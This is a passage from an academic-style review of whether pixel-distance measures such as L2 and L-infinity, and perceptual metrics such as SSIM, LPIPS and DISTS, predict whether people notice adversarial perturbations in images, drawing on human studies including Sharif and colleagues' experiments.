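The poor result for L-infinity matters because many attackers use it to set their budgets. L-infinity probably did poorly because it ignores how many values have changed. Changing one value by 8 steps gives the same L-infinity distance as changing all 268,203 values by 8 steps, though the second change is 518 times larger in L2. Attacks that spread their changes differently can therefore have the same L-infinity distance but differ greatly in visibility. The experiment supports using L2 to measure adversarial noise, but gives much weaker support for an L-infinity budget such as 8/255.

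### Why PSNR and L2 are the same measure

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the usual way for engineers to report mean squared error. It is measured in decibels (dB), and for pixel values from 0 to 255

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 20 · log₁₀(255√N) − 20 · log₁₀(L2)

For images of the same size, the first term on the right is constant, about 102.4 dB in this experiment. PSNR therefore falls as L2 rises, by about 6 dB each time L2 doubles. If every value changes by 8 steps, MSE is 64 and PSNR is 30.1 dB. PSNR and L2 rank images in opposite orders, so their rank correlations with human ratings have the same magnitude, 0.958.

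PSNR has a higher linear correlation than L2, 0.962 against 0.914, because it uses the logarithm of the distance, which changes the spacing between values. For example, suppose three images have L2 distances of 1, 10 and 100 and ratings of 5, 4 and 3. Their PSNRs are evenly spaced, 20 dB apart, and correlate perfectly with the ratings, while the L2 distances have a linear correlation of only −0.90. Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve with five adjustable numbers to each measure before calculating the linear correlation, but that family of curves evidently suited the decibel scale better than the raw distance. A researcher who took the logarithm of L2 first would get the same result as for PSNR. The gap of 0.048 comes from the curve fitting, since PSNR has no information about these images that L2 lacks.

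### How much the wide range of damage helped

The high rank correlation of 0.958 was easy to reach in this experiment because the strongest settings went well past what attackers normally use, and almost any measure can tell an untouched picture from a ruined one. Fezza and colleagues list the FGSM strengths as 0.002, 0.03, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.4 but don't give the pixel scale. The largest is 102 steps out of 255 if pixels ran from 0 to 1, or 51 if they ran from −1 to 1. On either scale, at least two of the five strengths exceeded 8/255 for each of the four attacks with an ε setting.

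Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, describe this problem, known as restriction of range, in tests of quality metrics. They simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and divided them into three equal groups from low to high. The correlations within the groups differed substantially from 0.80. For normally distributed data, the correlation in the middle third works out to only about 0.31, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

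A metric used to set a budget needs to be accurate near the threshold of visibility, which the ITU puts at 4.5 on the 1-to-5 rating scale. After curve fitting, the root-mean-square error in predicting the average rating was 0.357 points for PSNR and 0.533 for L2. These errors are modest relative to the full scale but large near the threshold, since an image with a predicted rating of 4.5 could easily have a true average of 4.2 or 4.8. The errors may be smaller at that end of the scale, but Fezza and colleagues don't report them separately.

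Mohammadi and colleagues separated small changes from large ones, though they studied compression damage rather than adversarial noise. Across 300 compressed images, PSNR calculated from brightness had a rank correlation of 0.812 with the damage people perceived. The correlation was 0.784 among the 115 images at or below one just-noticeable difference, and 0.400 among the 185 above it. A narrower range of damage tends to lower a correlation, but the range was narrower in the group with the higher correlation, so restriction of range can't explain the gap. This supports the view that pixel distance works for small changes. However, SSIM did better throughout, with correlations of 0.911 overall, 0.864 at or below the threshold and 0.704 above it.

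Older studies support the "noise-like" half of the claim. TID2008 is a collection of rated pictures with 17 types of distortion. According to *Color image quality assessment measure using multivariate generalized Gaussian distribution* (2014), PSNR had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the ratings for ordinary random noise, against 0.809 for multi-scale SSIM, which compares images at several resolutions. Over all 17 types together, PSNR's correlation was only 0.525. *Full-reference image quality assessment by combining global and local distortion measures* (2014) reports that PSNR did much better than most metrics on seven types of noise in the same collection. The result of Fezza and colleagues looks like another example, since people seem to judge the distortion from gradient-based attacks much as they judge noise.

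PSNR loses this advantage when distortions are mixed. Saini and colleagues report PSNR rank correlations from 0.673 to 0.873 on four collections of varied distortions, and 0.255 on a fifth that contains the output of image-restoring and image-generating networks. In one of the collections, a brightened photograph and a blurred one had equal PSNR but average ratings of 4.4 and 1.2. The case for pixel distance also doesn't cover attacks that change colour or content. Fazlija and colleagues found that none of 15 full-reference metrics reliably followed people's judgments across six unrestricted attacks.

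### Tests on newer attacks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on this defence, though none repeats the design of Fezza and colleagues. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw an original photograph beside an altered one and said which was altered, or that both were the same. They were right 35 per cent of the time at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 60.8 per cent at 8/255 and 88.3 per cent at 16/255. Within this one attack, the noise was easier to see at larger pixel distances, as expected from the local argument.

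The paper treats the 35 per cent at 4/255 as chance because there were three possible answers, but that assumes volunteers who saw no difference guessed evenly among them. They had every reason to answer "the same", which was always wrong, so anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent of the judgments could reflect real detection. By the same reasoning, the share at 8/255 is between 41 and 61 per cent.

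Participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) were better at spotting noise. In that study, 330 people looked at photographs of birds online, one at a time, and said whether each was perturbed. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, 1/255 and 2/255, but identified most perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80 per cent at 8/255. They had seen perturbed and unperturbed examples beforehand, which probably helped. These results mean that pixel distance can be good enough only for noise below the budget the field uses most often.

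Yet in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who also judged single images flagged only 27.4 per cent of the altered ones at a budget of 8, and 42 per cent at 16. The pictures and the attack were different, and the same L-infinity distance was evidently not equally visible. A second test in that paper compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Ten participants saw ten images from each attack and chose the 20 of the 40 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the remaining two. Ten people is a small sample, but the gap between 84 and 30 per cent is wide and fits the weak correlation that Fezza and colleagues found for L-infinity.

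This case also depends on attacks continuing to produce noise. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that processes each picture at several resolutions at once. Within a budget of 8/255, the successful perturbations "not infrequently affected human perception in similar ways", so people might also see a different object. This is an informal observation on small images, without a study of observers, but it is what one would expect from the geometry. If a classifier relies on the same features as people do, an attack on it will push the image in directions with large eigenvalues. The average eigenvalue, which makes L2 a good measure of random noise, underestimates how visible changes in those directions are.

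## The case for perceptual metrics, and the case for relying on people

One remedy for the shortcomings of Lp distances is to use a full-reference metric that gives more weight to the changes people see best. SSIM does this with a formula based on a theory of vision, and LPIPS does it with a neural network trained on photographs. Some researchers doubt that any formula can replace human observers, and one group has involved people directly in the search for adversarial images.

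### How SSIM compares two images

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) noted in *Image Quality Assessment* that the light reaching the eye from a surface is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance. A brighter lamp therefore changes the brightness and contrast of a scene but not the shapes in it. They assumed that human vision is highly adapted to picking out those shapes, which they called structure. If so, a metric that separates changes in structure from changes in brightness and contrast should come close to human judgments.

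SSIM compares the images one small window at a time. Let x be the pixel values in a window of the reference image and y the values in the same place in the changed image. Their averages are μx and μy, and their standard deviations, which measure contrast, are σx and σy. The covariance σxy is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik (2003), in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, write the three terms as follows:

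- Brightness: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
- Structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

Each term equals 1 when the windows match. The structure term is essentially the correlation between the windows, and it falls below zero if one looks like a negative of the other. SSIM is the product l · c · s. With C3 set to half of C2, the last two terms combine and the product becomes

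SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. C1 is (0.01 × L)² and C2 is (0.03 × L)², where L is the range of pixel values. For pixels from 0 to 1, C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009. An earlier version had no constants and was unstable in flat areas. For example, a flat grey window would score 0, the same as an unrelated window, after gaining noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is about a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values. C2 raises that score to 0.999.

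Now take a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and change it in two ways.

Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the mean to 0.6 and leaves the standard deviation and the pattern alone. Only the brightness term changes:

SSIM = (2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.0001) / (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the mean at about 0.5. The variance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and the covariance stays at 0.01 because the noise is unrelated to the picture:

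SSIM = (2 × 0.01 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.68

The average squared change is 0.01 in both cases, so each L2 distance is about 1.1 for a window of 121 pixels. Most of SSIM's penalty for the noise comes from the structure term, which drops to 0.72, while the contrast term is still 0.94.

SSIM also reflects masking, the way texture hides changes. The table gives SSIM for two strengths of random noise on windows with different amounts of texture. In the right-hand column, the noise moves every pixel up or down by 8 steps out of 255, the largest change the common L-infinity limit allows.

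| Standard deviation of the original window | Noise of standard deviation 0.1 | Random changes of ±8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (smooth) | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 (strong texture) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Within each column, the L2 distance is the same. The brightness term behaves similarly, since it depends mainly on the ratio of the two averages. Adding 0.1 lowers the term to 0.98 if the window's average is 0.5, but to 0.80 if the average is 0.1. This roughly matches Weber's law, under which the smallest brightness change people notice is proportional to the background brightness.

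Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary and report that their results hardly depended on them. But they tested compressed photographs, and the choice matters most for faint noise on a smooth background. Without C2, the 0.53 in the table would be 0.17. An SSIM budget for adversarial noise therefore depends on a constant that nobody fitted to the visibility of such noise.

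To score a whole image, SSIM moves an 11-by-11 window across it one pixel at a time and averages the results. Pixels near the centre of each window count most, with weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. SSIM's designers used local windows partly because the eye sees only a small area sharply at any moment. But the average can hide local damage. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 83,521 window positions, and a damaged block of 10 by 10 pixels overlaps only 400 of them. Even if SSIM fell to 0 in all 400, the average would still be 0.995 if it stayed at 1 everywhere else.

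People can also sometimes see a change when SSIM is high. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness and 0.92 for stretched contrast, but between 0.69 and 0.77 for speckles, blur and JPEG compression. That order fits how good the pictures look. However, a uniform shift with an MSE of 210 is 14.5 steps, and Sen and colleagues found that people noticed such a shift in a panda photograph at a median of 9.5 steps. Wang and colleagues would not count this as a failure, because they designed SSIM to measure quality rather than whether a change is visible, and they argue that some plainly visible changes are hardly objectionable.

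SSIM's other weakness is that, like L2, it compares pixels in the same positions. Moving one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every window into its negative and gives an SSIM of −0.996. A plain grey image scores 0.004 against the same stripes, so SSIM, like L2, wrongly ranks the grey image as the closer match.

### Adding scale and colour

How much detail people can see depends on the display and the viewing distance. Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) allows for this by comparing the images at five resolutions. To produce each lower resolution, it blurs both images slightly and keeps every second pixel in each direction. It compares contrast and structure at every scale, but brightness only at the coarsest. It then raises the results to exponents that determine how much each scale counts, and multiplies them together. The exponents are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and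 0.1333, from the finest scale to the coarsest.

Suppose contrast times structure is 0.68 at one scale and 1 at all the others. If that scale is the finest, the overall score is 0.68^0.0448, or about 0.98. If it is the middle scale, the score is 0.68^0.3001, or about 0.89. Fine grain therefore lowers the score much less than coarser blotches do.

Wang and colleagues derived the exponents in MS-SSIM from an experiment with eight people, one of them an author. They distorted ten small photographs at one of five scales at a time, with 12 strengths of damage at each scale. Viewing the results from a fixed distance, each person picked one picture per scale so that all five looked equally good. The exponents peak at the middle scales, much as the contrast sensitivity of the eye does. The researchers did not take them from the sensitivity curve because it describes barely visible gratings, and they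 wanted to compare complex images with visible damage. Because the exponents come from visible damage, MS-SSIM may be a poor measure of adversarial noise, much of which is barely visible.

In the original tests, SSIM worked on brightness alone, so a change of hue at constant brightness would not have affected it. Colour-difference formulas fill that gap. The best known, CIEDE2000, scores the difference between two colours. It first converts the red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give a rough guide to the result:

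- below 1, people can't see the difference
- from 1 to 2, they see it if they look closely
- from 2 to 10, they see it at a glance
- above 10, they see two different colours.

Unlike an Lp distance, CIEDE2000 has a unit tied to what people see. But it compares only one pair of pixels at a time, so attackers score a whole image by accumulating the differences over all pixels. Like an Lp distance, the total does not depend on how the changes are arranged.

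### How LPIPS measures distance inside a network

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) derives its measure from image classifiers rather than from written rules about vision. These classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to more complex patterns such as parts of objects.

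LPIPS turns the activations into a distance in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same trained network and save the activations of several layers, five in the case of the classifiers AlexNet and VGG.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the activations of all channels as a list, and divide the list by its Euclidean length so that its new length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
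4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the averages of all the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ,ₕw − ŷ₀ₗ,ₕw)‖²

where ŷ and ŷ₀ are the lists after step 2, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, wₗ is its list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

The second step makes LPIPS respond to the mix of patterns at each position, not to their overall strength. Suppose two channels at one position have activations (3, 4) in the original image. The length is 5, and dividing by it gives (0.6, 0.8). If the changed image has (6, 8), it also becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the position adds nothing to the distance. If it has (4, 3), it becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the position adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 with both weights at 1, or 0.04 with weights of 1 and 0.

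The weights were learned from the human choices in BAPPS, the large collection of three-image forced choices. For each triplet, Zhang and colleagues computed the two LPIPS distances and fed them to a small extra network, which predicted what people had chosen. They then adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. Whenever a weight became negative, they reset it to 0, since a larger difference in one channel should not reduce the distance between two images. In the standard version they left the classifier unchanged, so LPIPS had only 1,152 weights to learn with AlexNet and 1,472 with VGG. About half of AlexNet's weights ended at 0, with 80 per cent at 0 in the first layer and 28 per cent in the last.

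Zhang and colleagues argue that any system that learns to predict important things about the world from images, whether a brain or a network, ends up with a representation in which similar-looking images lie close together. On this view, judging similarity is not a separate faculty, so a network trained to tell dogs from cats can also match people's judgments of blur. In support, they report that networks trained on quite different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, matched people about as well as classifiers did, while networks with random weights were little better than L2.

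LPIPS may be unreliable on adversarial images. Adversarial examples exist because a classifier's activations can change a great deal when people see no difference. LPIPS is computed from such activations, so it could give a large distance for an invisible change, or a small distance for a visible change that barely affects the activations.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, nevertheless proposed replacing Lp distance with LPIPS in attacks and defences. Their ideal is a true perceptual distance with a threshold below which people can't tell two images apart. The threshold may differ between images. Since nobody can compute that distance, they use LPIPS with a fixed budget instead. Their version leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum, so an unweighted LPIPS distance of 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' formula is 0.5 in theirs.

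With the square root, LPIPS is the L2 distance between two lists of normalised activations. For small changes, it therefore supplies the table G from the local argument, which determines how easy each direction is to see. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks uses this table to find the small step that misleads the classifier most for a given LPIPS distance. The result depends on how well the network's easy and hard directions match the eye's.

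### DISTS and DreamSim

LPIPS still compares activations position by position, though in the later layers each position covers a large area. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) use a photograph of grass to show why this is a problem. They compare it with a compressed copy and with a different patch of the same lawn. People find the second patch closer to the original in quality because they don't track individual blades. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all give the compressed copy the better score.

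Their metric, DISTS, applies the ideas of SSIM to the channels of VGG. For each channel, it calculates the average activation over the whole image and compares the averages of the two images with SSIM's brightness formula. Ding and colleagues call this the texture term. A second term, for structure, measures how well the two grids of activations match position by position, using the covariance. The distance is

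D = 1 − Σ (α · texture + β · structure),

where the sum runs over all channels and the learned weights α and β add up to 1.

Ding and colleagues tested how well these averages summarize a texture by changing random noise until its channel averages matched those of a texture photograph. The result looked like a new sample of the same texture. There are only 1,475 averages, far fewer than the pixels in a photograph, so many different images could have matched.

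DISTS also changes how the VGG network shrinks its grids. VGG keeps the largest activation in each small block, which can create false patterns, so DISTS instead takes the square root of a blurred average of the squared activations. DISTS adds the image itself as an extra layer because VGG discards information at every stage, so two different images can have the same activations. Including the pixels lets DISTS distinguish them.

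Ding and colleagues showed what the extra layer is for by starting from an image of pure noise and altering it step by step to reduce its distance from a reference photograph. They recovered the photograph with DISTS, but using LPIPS recovered only most of it and left visible flaws, even though the distance had fallen substantially. An image can therefore have a low LPIPS distance and still be visibly damaged, at least after it has been optimised to reduce that distance.

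The weights in DISTS were trained to match human ratings of 81 photographs with 25 types of distortion at five strengths each. They were also trained to give a small distance to pairs of patches cut from the same texture. For the raw pixels of the moved stripes, the texture term is 1 because the average brightness hasn't changed, but the structure term is close to −1, so the DISTS score depends partly on how the training balanced the two. Because DISTS uses whole-image averages, it can't produce a map of where the damage is, as SSIM can. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, as its title suggests, is an attempt to bring local comparison back.

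In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) looked beyond pixels to similarities such as whether two photographs share a layout, a pose or the number of objects. Comparing blurred or noisy versions of a photograph does little to test these similarities, and the 64 by 64 pixel patches in BAPPS rarely show them. The team used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures from prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category, and arranged them in triplets of a reference and two variations. People chose the variation that looked more similar to the reference. Fu and colleagues kept only the triplets on which different people gave the same answer, about 20,000 in all.

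DreamSim measures distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a large vision network computes for a whole image. Fu and colleagues tuned such networks on the human choices. ISP RAS's *Source code for wibench.metrics.dreamsim.dreamsim*, part of a software benchmark from a Russian research institute, loads files for three of these networks: DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The resulting metric responds mainly to foreground objects and meaning, but also to colour and layout.

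This makes DreamSim a poor guide to whether people can see a perturbation. Both variations in a triplet usually look obviously different from the reference, and people judge which one is more similar to it. DreamSim is better suited to unrestricted attacks, where the attacker wants to preserve what a picture shows and doesn't mind if a side-by-side comparison reveals the change.

Fu and colleagues described LPIPS as the predominant perceptual metric in 2023. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 were still using several kinds, including PSNR and SSIM in Mohammadi and colleagues' tests and Saini and colleagues' neural-network distance, JLD. Attackers can also choose between metrics, since Rony and colleagues' algorithm can minimise L1, L2, CIEDE2000 or LPIPS. How well these metrics predict human judgments varies with the type of distortion.

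### Why some researchers would rather ask people

Wang and colleagues, who created SSIM, wrote that asking people is the only correct way to measure the quality of pictures meant for human eyes, and that a formula is useful because asking is slow and expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise conceded that finding the set of all imperceptible adversarial examples would take a human in the loop, and they offered LPIPS as an approximation.

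A more radical view is that the approximation can't be good in general. A full-reference metric receives two images and returns one number, but whether a person sees a difference also depends on the task, the viewing time and whether the original is available for comparison. If people can tell a pair of images apart in one test but not in another, a single score with a single budget must be wrong about one of the tests. Better training data can't fix this, because the images don't contain information about these conditions.

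The task given to observers matters because images can be similar in different ways. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle to show that people may choose whether to judge color or shape. Wang and colleagues add that the same observer gives the same image different scores under different instructions.

Viewing time matters because people need time to find a small change, and a viewer with both pictures on a desk could take minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' forced-choice test, people spent about three seconds on each judgment. In their separate visibility test, people saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Because the questions differed, comparing the two tests doesn't show how much viewing time mattered.

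Every full-reference metric requires the original image, but someone scrolling past a picture on a website has never seen the original and can't notice, for example, that a parked car has changed colour.

Defenders of metrics can fairly reply that the conditions should be fixed first. MS-SSIM's exponents, for example, come from people who sat at a distance where 32 pixels spanned one degree of vision. The argument from context shows that no single metric and budget suits every purpose, but a metric could still work for a stated task, display and viewing time.

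The objection that attackers search for a metric's mistakes is harder to answer. A metric may match human judgements of ordinary blur and noise, but an attack that minimises it will drift towards changes it underweights, as happened when Ding and colleagues optimised LPIPS. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) shows that metrics without neural networks can have the same problem. Its metric, LASI, needs no training. For every pixel, LASI finds the 12 weights that best predict nearby pixel values from their own neighbours, then measures how much these weights differ between two images. The paper compares LASI with LPIPS by holding one metric constant while pushing the other as high or low as possible, and each metric exposed failures of the other. A person viewing images during the search would have a chance to reject such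 failures as they appear.

### People inside the search

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built a search of this kind. They wanted to avoid using a distance formula because they had noticed that a stop sign looked fuzzy after an average pixel change of only 4 per cent.

Most attacks need a numerical distance, and often its gradient, but people are much better at picking which of several pictures looks closest to the original than at putting a number on the distance. Salamati and colleagues therefore chose CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs only a list of the best candidates. In each round, it generates a set of randomly altered images around a current average and hides those that the classifier still labels correctly. A person compares the remaining images with the original and picks the most similar ones. The algorithm then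 moves its average towards the chosen images and adjusts the kinds of change it tries in the next round.

If people disagreed widely about which images look closest, the result would depend on who judged them. To check how much people agree, the researchers recruited 20 students and researchers aged 22 to 36 who didn't know the purpose of the study. They used ten source images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. For each source image, participants saw up to 20 altered, misclassified versions from the third round of a search and picked the five that looked closest to the source.

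Salamati and colleagues then measured how far each person's five picks were from the group's. For each image a person picked, they took the share of participants who had not picked it, then added the five shares. The score is 0 if everyone picks the same five. People scored 0.73 on average, while the five images with the smallest L1 distance, the sum of all absolute pixel changes, scored 1.18. The researchers conclude that people agree with each other to within one choice and that L1 ranks images differently from people.

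The difference between people and L1 is smaller than that summary suggests. A score of 0.73 means that, on average, 85 per cent of participants had chosen each of a person's five images. For L1's five, the figure is 76 per cent. Five images picked at random would score 3.75 if all 20 candidates were shown, so L1 was much closer to the participants than to chance. The comparison also slightly favours people because each person's own choices count towards the group average; leaving them out raises 0.73 to about 0.77. The study had ten source images and no significance test, so it is modest evidence that people share a sense of closeness that L1 only partly captures.

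Salamati and colleagues give weaker evidence that human guidance produces better adversarial images. They show pairs made with L1 and with human choices, and judge the human-guided images to look better, particularly when the attack changes colours. However, they didn't ask independent observers to compare the pairs.

The main objection to relying on people is that it takes too much of their time. An ordinary attack may query the classifier thousands of times for one image, and a person can't inspect every step. Training a classifier to resist attacks would take even longer. With ten attack steps for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, one pass through the collection would require 13 million judgments. At three seconds each, that is about 10,800 hours, and training takes many passes.

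Salamati and colleagues reply that a search can get by with far fewer questions. They ran searches of 180 and 100 rounds, with the person picking 2 of 4 candidates in each round. Three rounds were enough with 20 candidates and attacks that only darken the red, green and blue channels. At three seconds a round, 180 rounds take nine minutes, which is practical for one image but adds up to 1,500 hours for a test set of 10,000. The three-round search needs so few rounds because it has only three numbers to adjust, and it is weak evidence about attacks that can change every pixel independently.

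People also make errors when comparing images. In Zhang and colleagues' test of visibility, 32 of the 40 control pairs were identical and the other 8 had heavy noise. People called 70.4 per cent of the control pairs the same. Even if they caught every noisy pair, they must have reported a difference in about 12 per cent of the identical ones. One person's answer about one image is therefore unreliable, and asking several people multiplies the work.

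It takes less of people's time to let a metric guide the search and have them judge only the finished images. For 1,000 images with five observers each, at three seconds per judgment, the judging takes a little over four hours. The observers would catch visible changes that the metric had let through, which tests sufficiency. But this arrangement can't test necessity, because the observers never see changes that the metric rejects but people would overlook.

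## Do people notice changes with a small pixel distance?

People can notice changes at distances that researchers have treated as small, and some make people see a different object. The best-known evidence comes from Sharif and colleagues, who ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. They wanted to refute sufficiency, the claim that two images look the same whenever the distance between them is within the budget. Ordinary attacks are designed only to mislead a classifier, so Sharif and colleagues also built images to mislead people.

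### Three studies with images built to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, 201 for the L0 study and 99 for each of the others. In the abstract of the published version, they give the total as 299, which doesn't match the group sizes.

Each participant saw only originals, only ordinary adversarial versions, or only versions built to mislead people too, so nobody could compare an altered image with its original. Participants identified what was in 25 images by choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The images were tiny, so each appeared at its original size and at two and four times that size.

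The L0 study used 75 greyscale images of handwritten digits from MNIST, each 28 by 28 pixels. For the ordinary set, the researchers ran a standard attack that could change up to 15 per cent of the pixels. It succeeded on 68 of the 75 digits and changed 4.9 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 38 of 784. For the misleading set, a member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output, and tried to change as few pixels as possible. These edits were slightly smaller, changing 4.5 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 35.

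The other two studies each used 100 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In the L2 study, the researchers started the attack from an image with high SSIM for the ordinary set and from one with low SSIM for the misleading set. They rescaled the perturbation after every step so that every altered image was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. In the L-infinity study, with a budget of 0.1, they adjusted the image after every step to raise SSIM for the ordinary set and lower it for the misleading set. The "ordinary" images in these two studies therefore probably looked better than those of a typical attack.

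The table gives the average share of images that participants named correctly:

| Distance | Images | Originals | Ordinary adversarial images | Images built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4.5 to 4.9% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 result is the cleanest comparison. Both altered sets were at the same distance from the originals, but accuracy was 89 per cent for one and 57 per cent for the other, so the pattern of the changes must account for the gap.

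The edited digits and the misleading photographs affected people differently. People labelled the edited digits correctly only 3 per cent of the time, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten labels, which means that they saw a different digit. The majority was wrong about all 75, yet average confidence was 4.19, compared with 4.47 for the originals. For the misleading photographs, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97 in the L2 study and from 4.45 to 3.04 in the L-infinity study. Those perturbations seem to have made many pictures hard to read without turning them into convincing pictures of something else.

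L0 is especially easy to exploit because it doesn't measure how much each pixel changes. Changing thirty-five pixels from black to white is enough to draw a pen stroke, and a short stroke or two can turn a 3 into an 8. The same number of scattered pixels would look like dirt. In an earlier experiment in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), people still named about 90 per cent of altered digits correctly when an attack meant to mislead a classifier had changed up to 14.29 per cent of the image. Much smaller changes misled people when a person had chosen the pixels.

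### Whether the result depends on tiny images and large budgets

An object in a 32-by-32 picture may be only a few pixels wide, so a modest perturbation can hide it. Participants misnamed 7 to 9 per cent of the photographs even when they were unaltered. Sharif and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for every classifier and task, but they note that researchers commonly use these image sets. They also argue that the same images should fool other networks, because the two they attacked were among the most resistant then known. This addresses doubts about the choice of classifier but not about the small size of the images.

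Some evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which small L2 perturbations made people misname full-size ImageNet photographs (cited in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). People were easier to fool when the attack had targeted a network trained to resist attacks.

A more serious problem is that the budgets are large. The L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that common budget allows an L2 distance of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The L2 budget of 6 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 28/255.

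Sharif and colleagues took their L-infinity budget from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues. For L2, they found no published limit below which changes are invisible, so they chose 6 because people still named the ordinary adversarial images accurately. They concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower budgets, but say that attacks might then fail to fool classifiers too.

That reply has not held up well. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, a network not trained to resist attacks correctly named 73.7 per cent of bird photographs, but only 0.15 per cent after an attack with a budget of 1/255. Even with such training, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 45.5 per cent at 8/255. Attacks can succeed at budgets far below those Sharif and colleagues used, so their studies do not show whether people would also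 misname images at 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by running AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on their best CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. They collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong. Three members of the team classified each image and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, was the fourth judge.

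An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7 per cent of the test set, no longer matched their labels. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the judges made the same wrong choice. Most of the rest were too unclear to name. These results give quantitative support to an informal remark in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that perturbations within 8/255 sometimes change what people see.

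Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would correctly name 90.5 per cent of all 10,000 attacked images. They assume people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the network got right, so their estimate works out to an accuracy of about 64 per cent on the other 2,629.

Three researchers judging their own project's images are a weak sample. They also named the attacked version of each picture before the clean one, and having already seen the picture may have exaggerated the drop. Some of the 727 may have been unclear to begin with. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, not people, and a search for images that mislead people might find more. For thumbnails at least, a budget of 8/255 doesn't guarantee that people will see the same object, let alone that the change will be invisible.

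### What a naming test misses

Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that naming, a lenient test, is only a proxy for similarity. They point out that some attackers need altered images that people can't tell from untouched ones, which calls for a different test.

The test's leniency weakens their conclusion about the ordinary adversarial images, though not their evidence against sufficiency. They conclude that 6 is a reasonable L2 bound because the drop from 93 to 89 per cent was not statistically significant. But the groups had only 25 and 38 people, and similar naming scores don't show that a change of 28 steps is invisible.

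### Noticing changes at 8/255 and below

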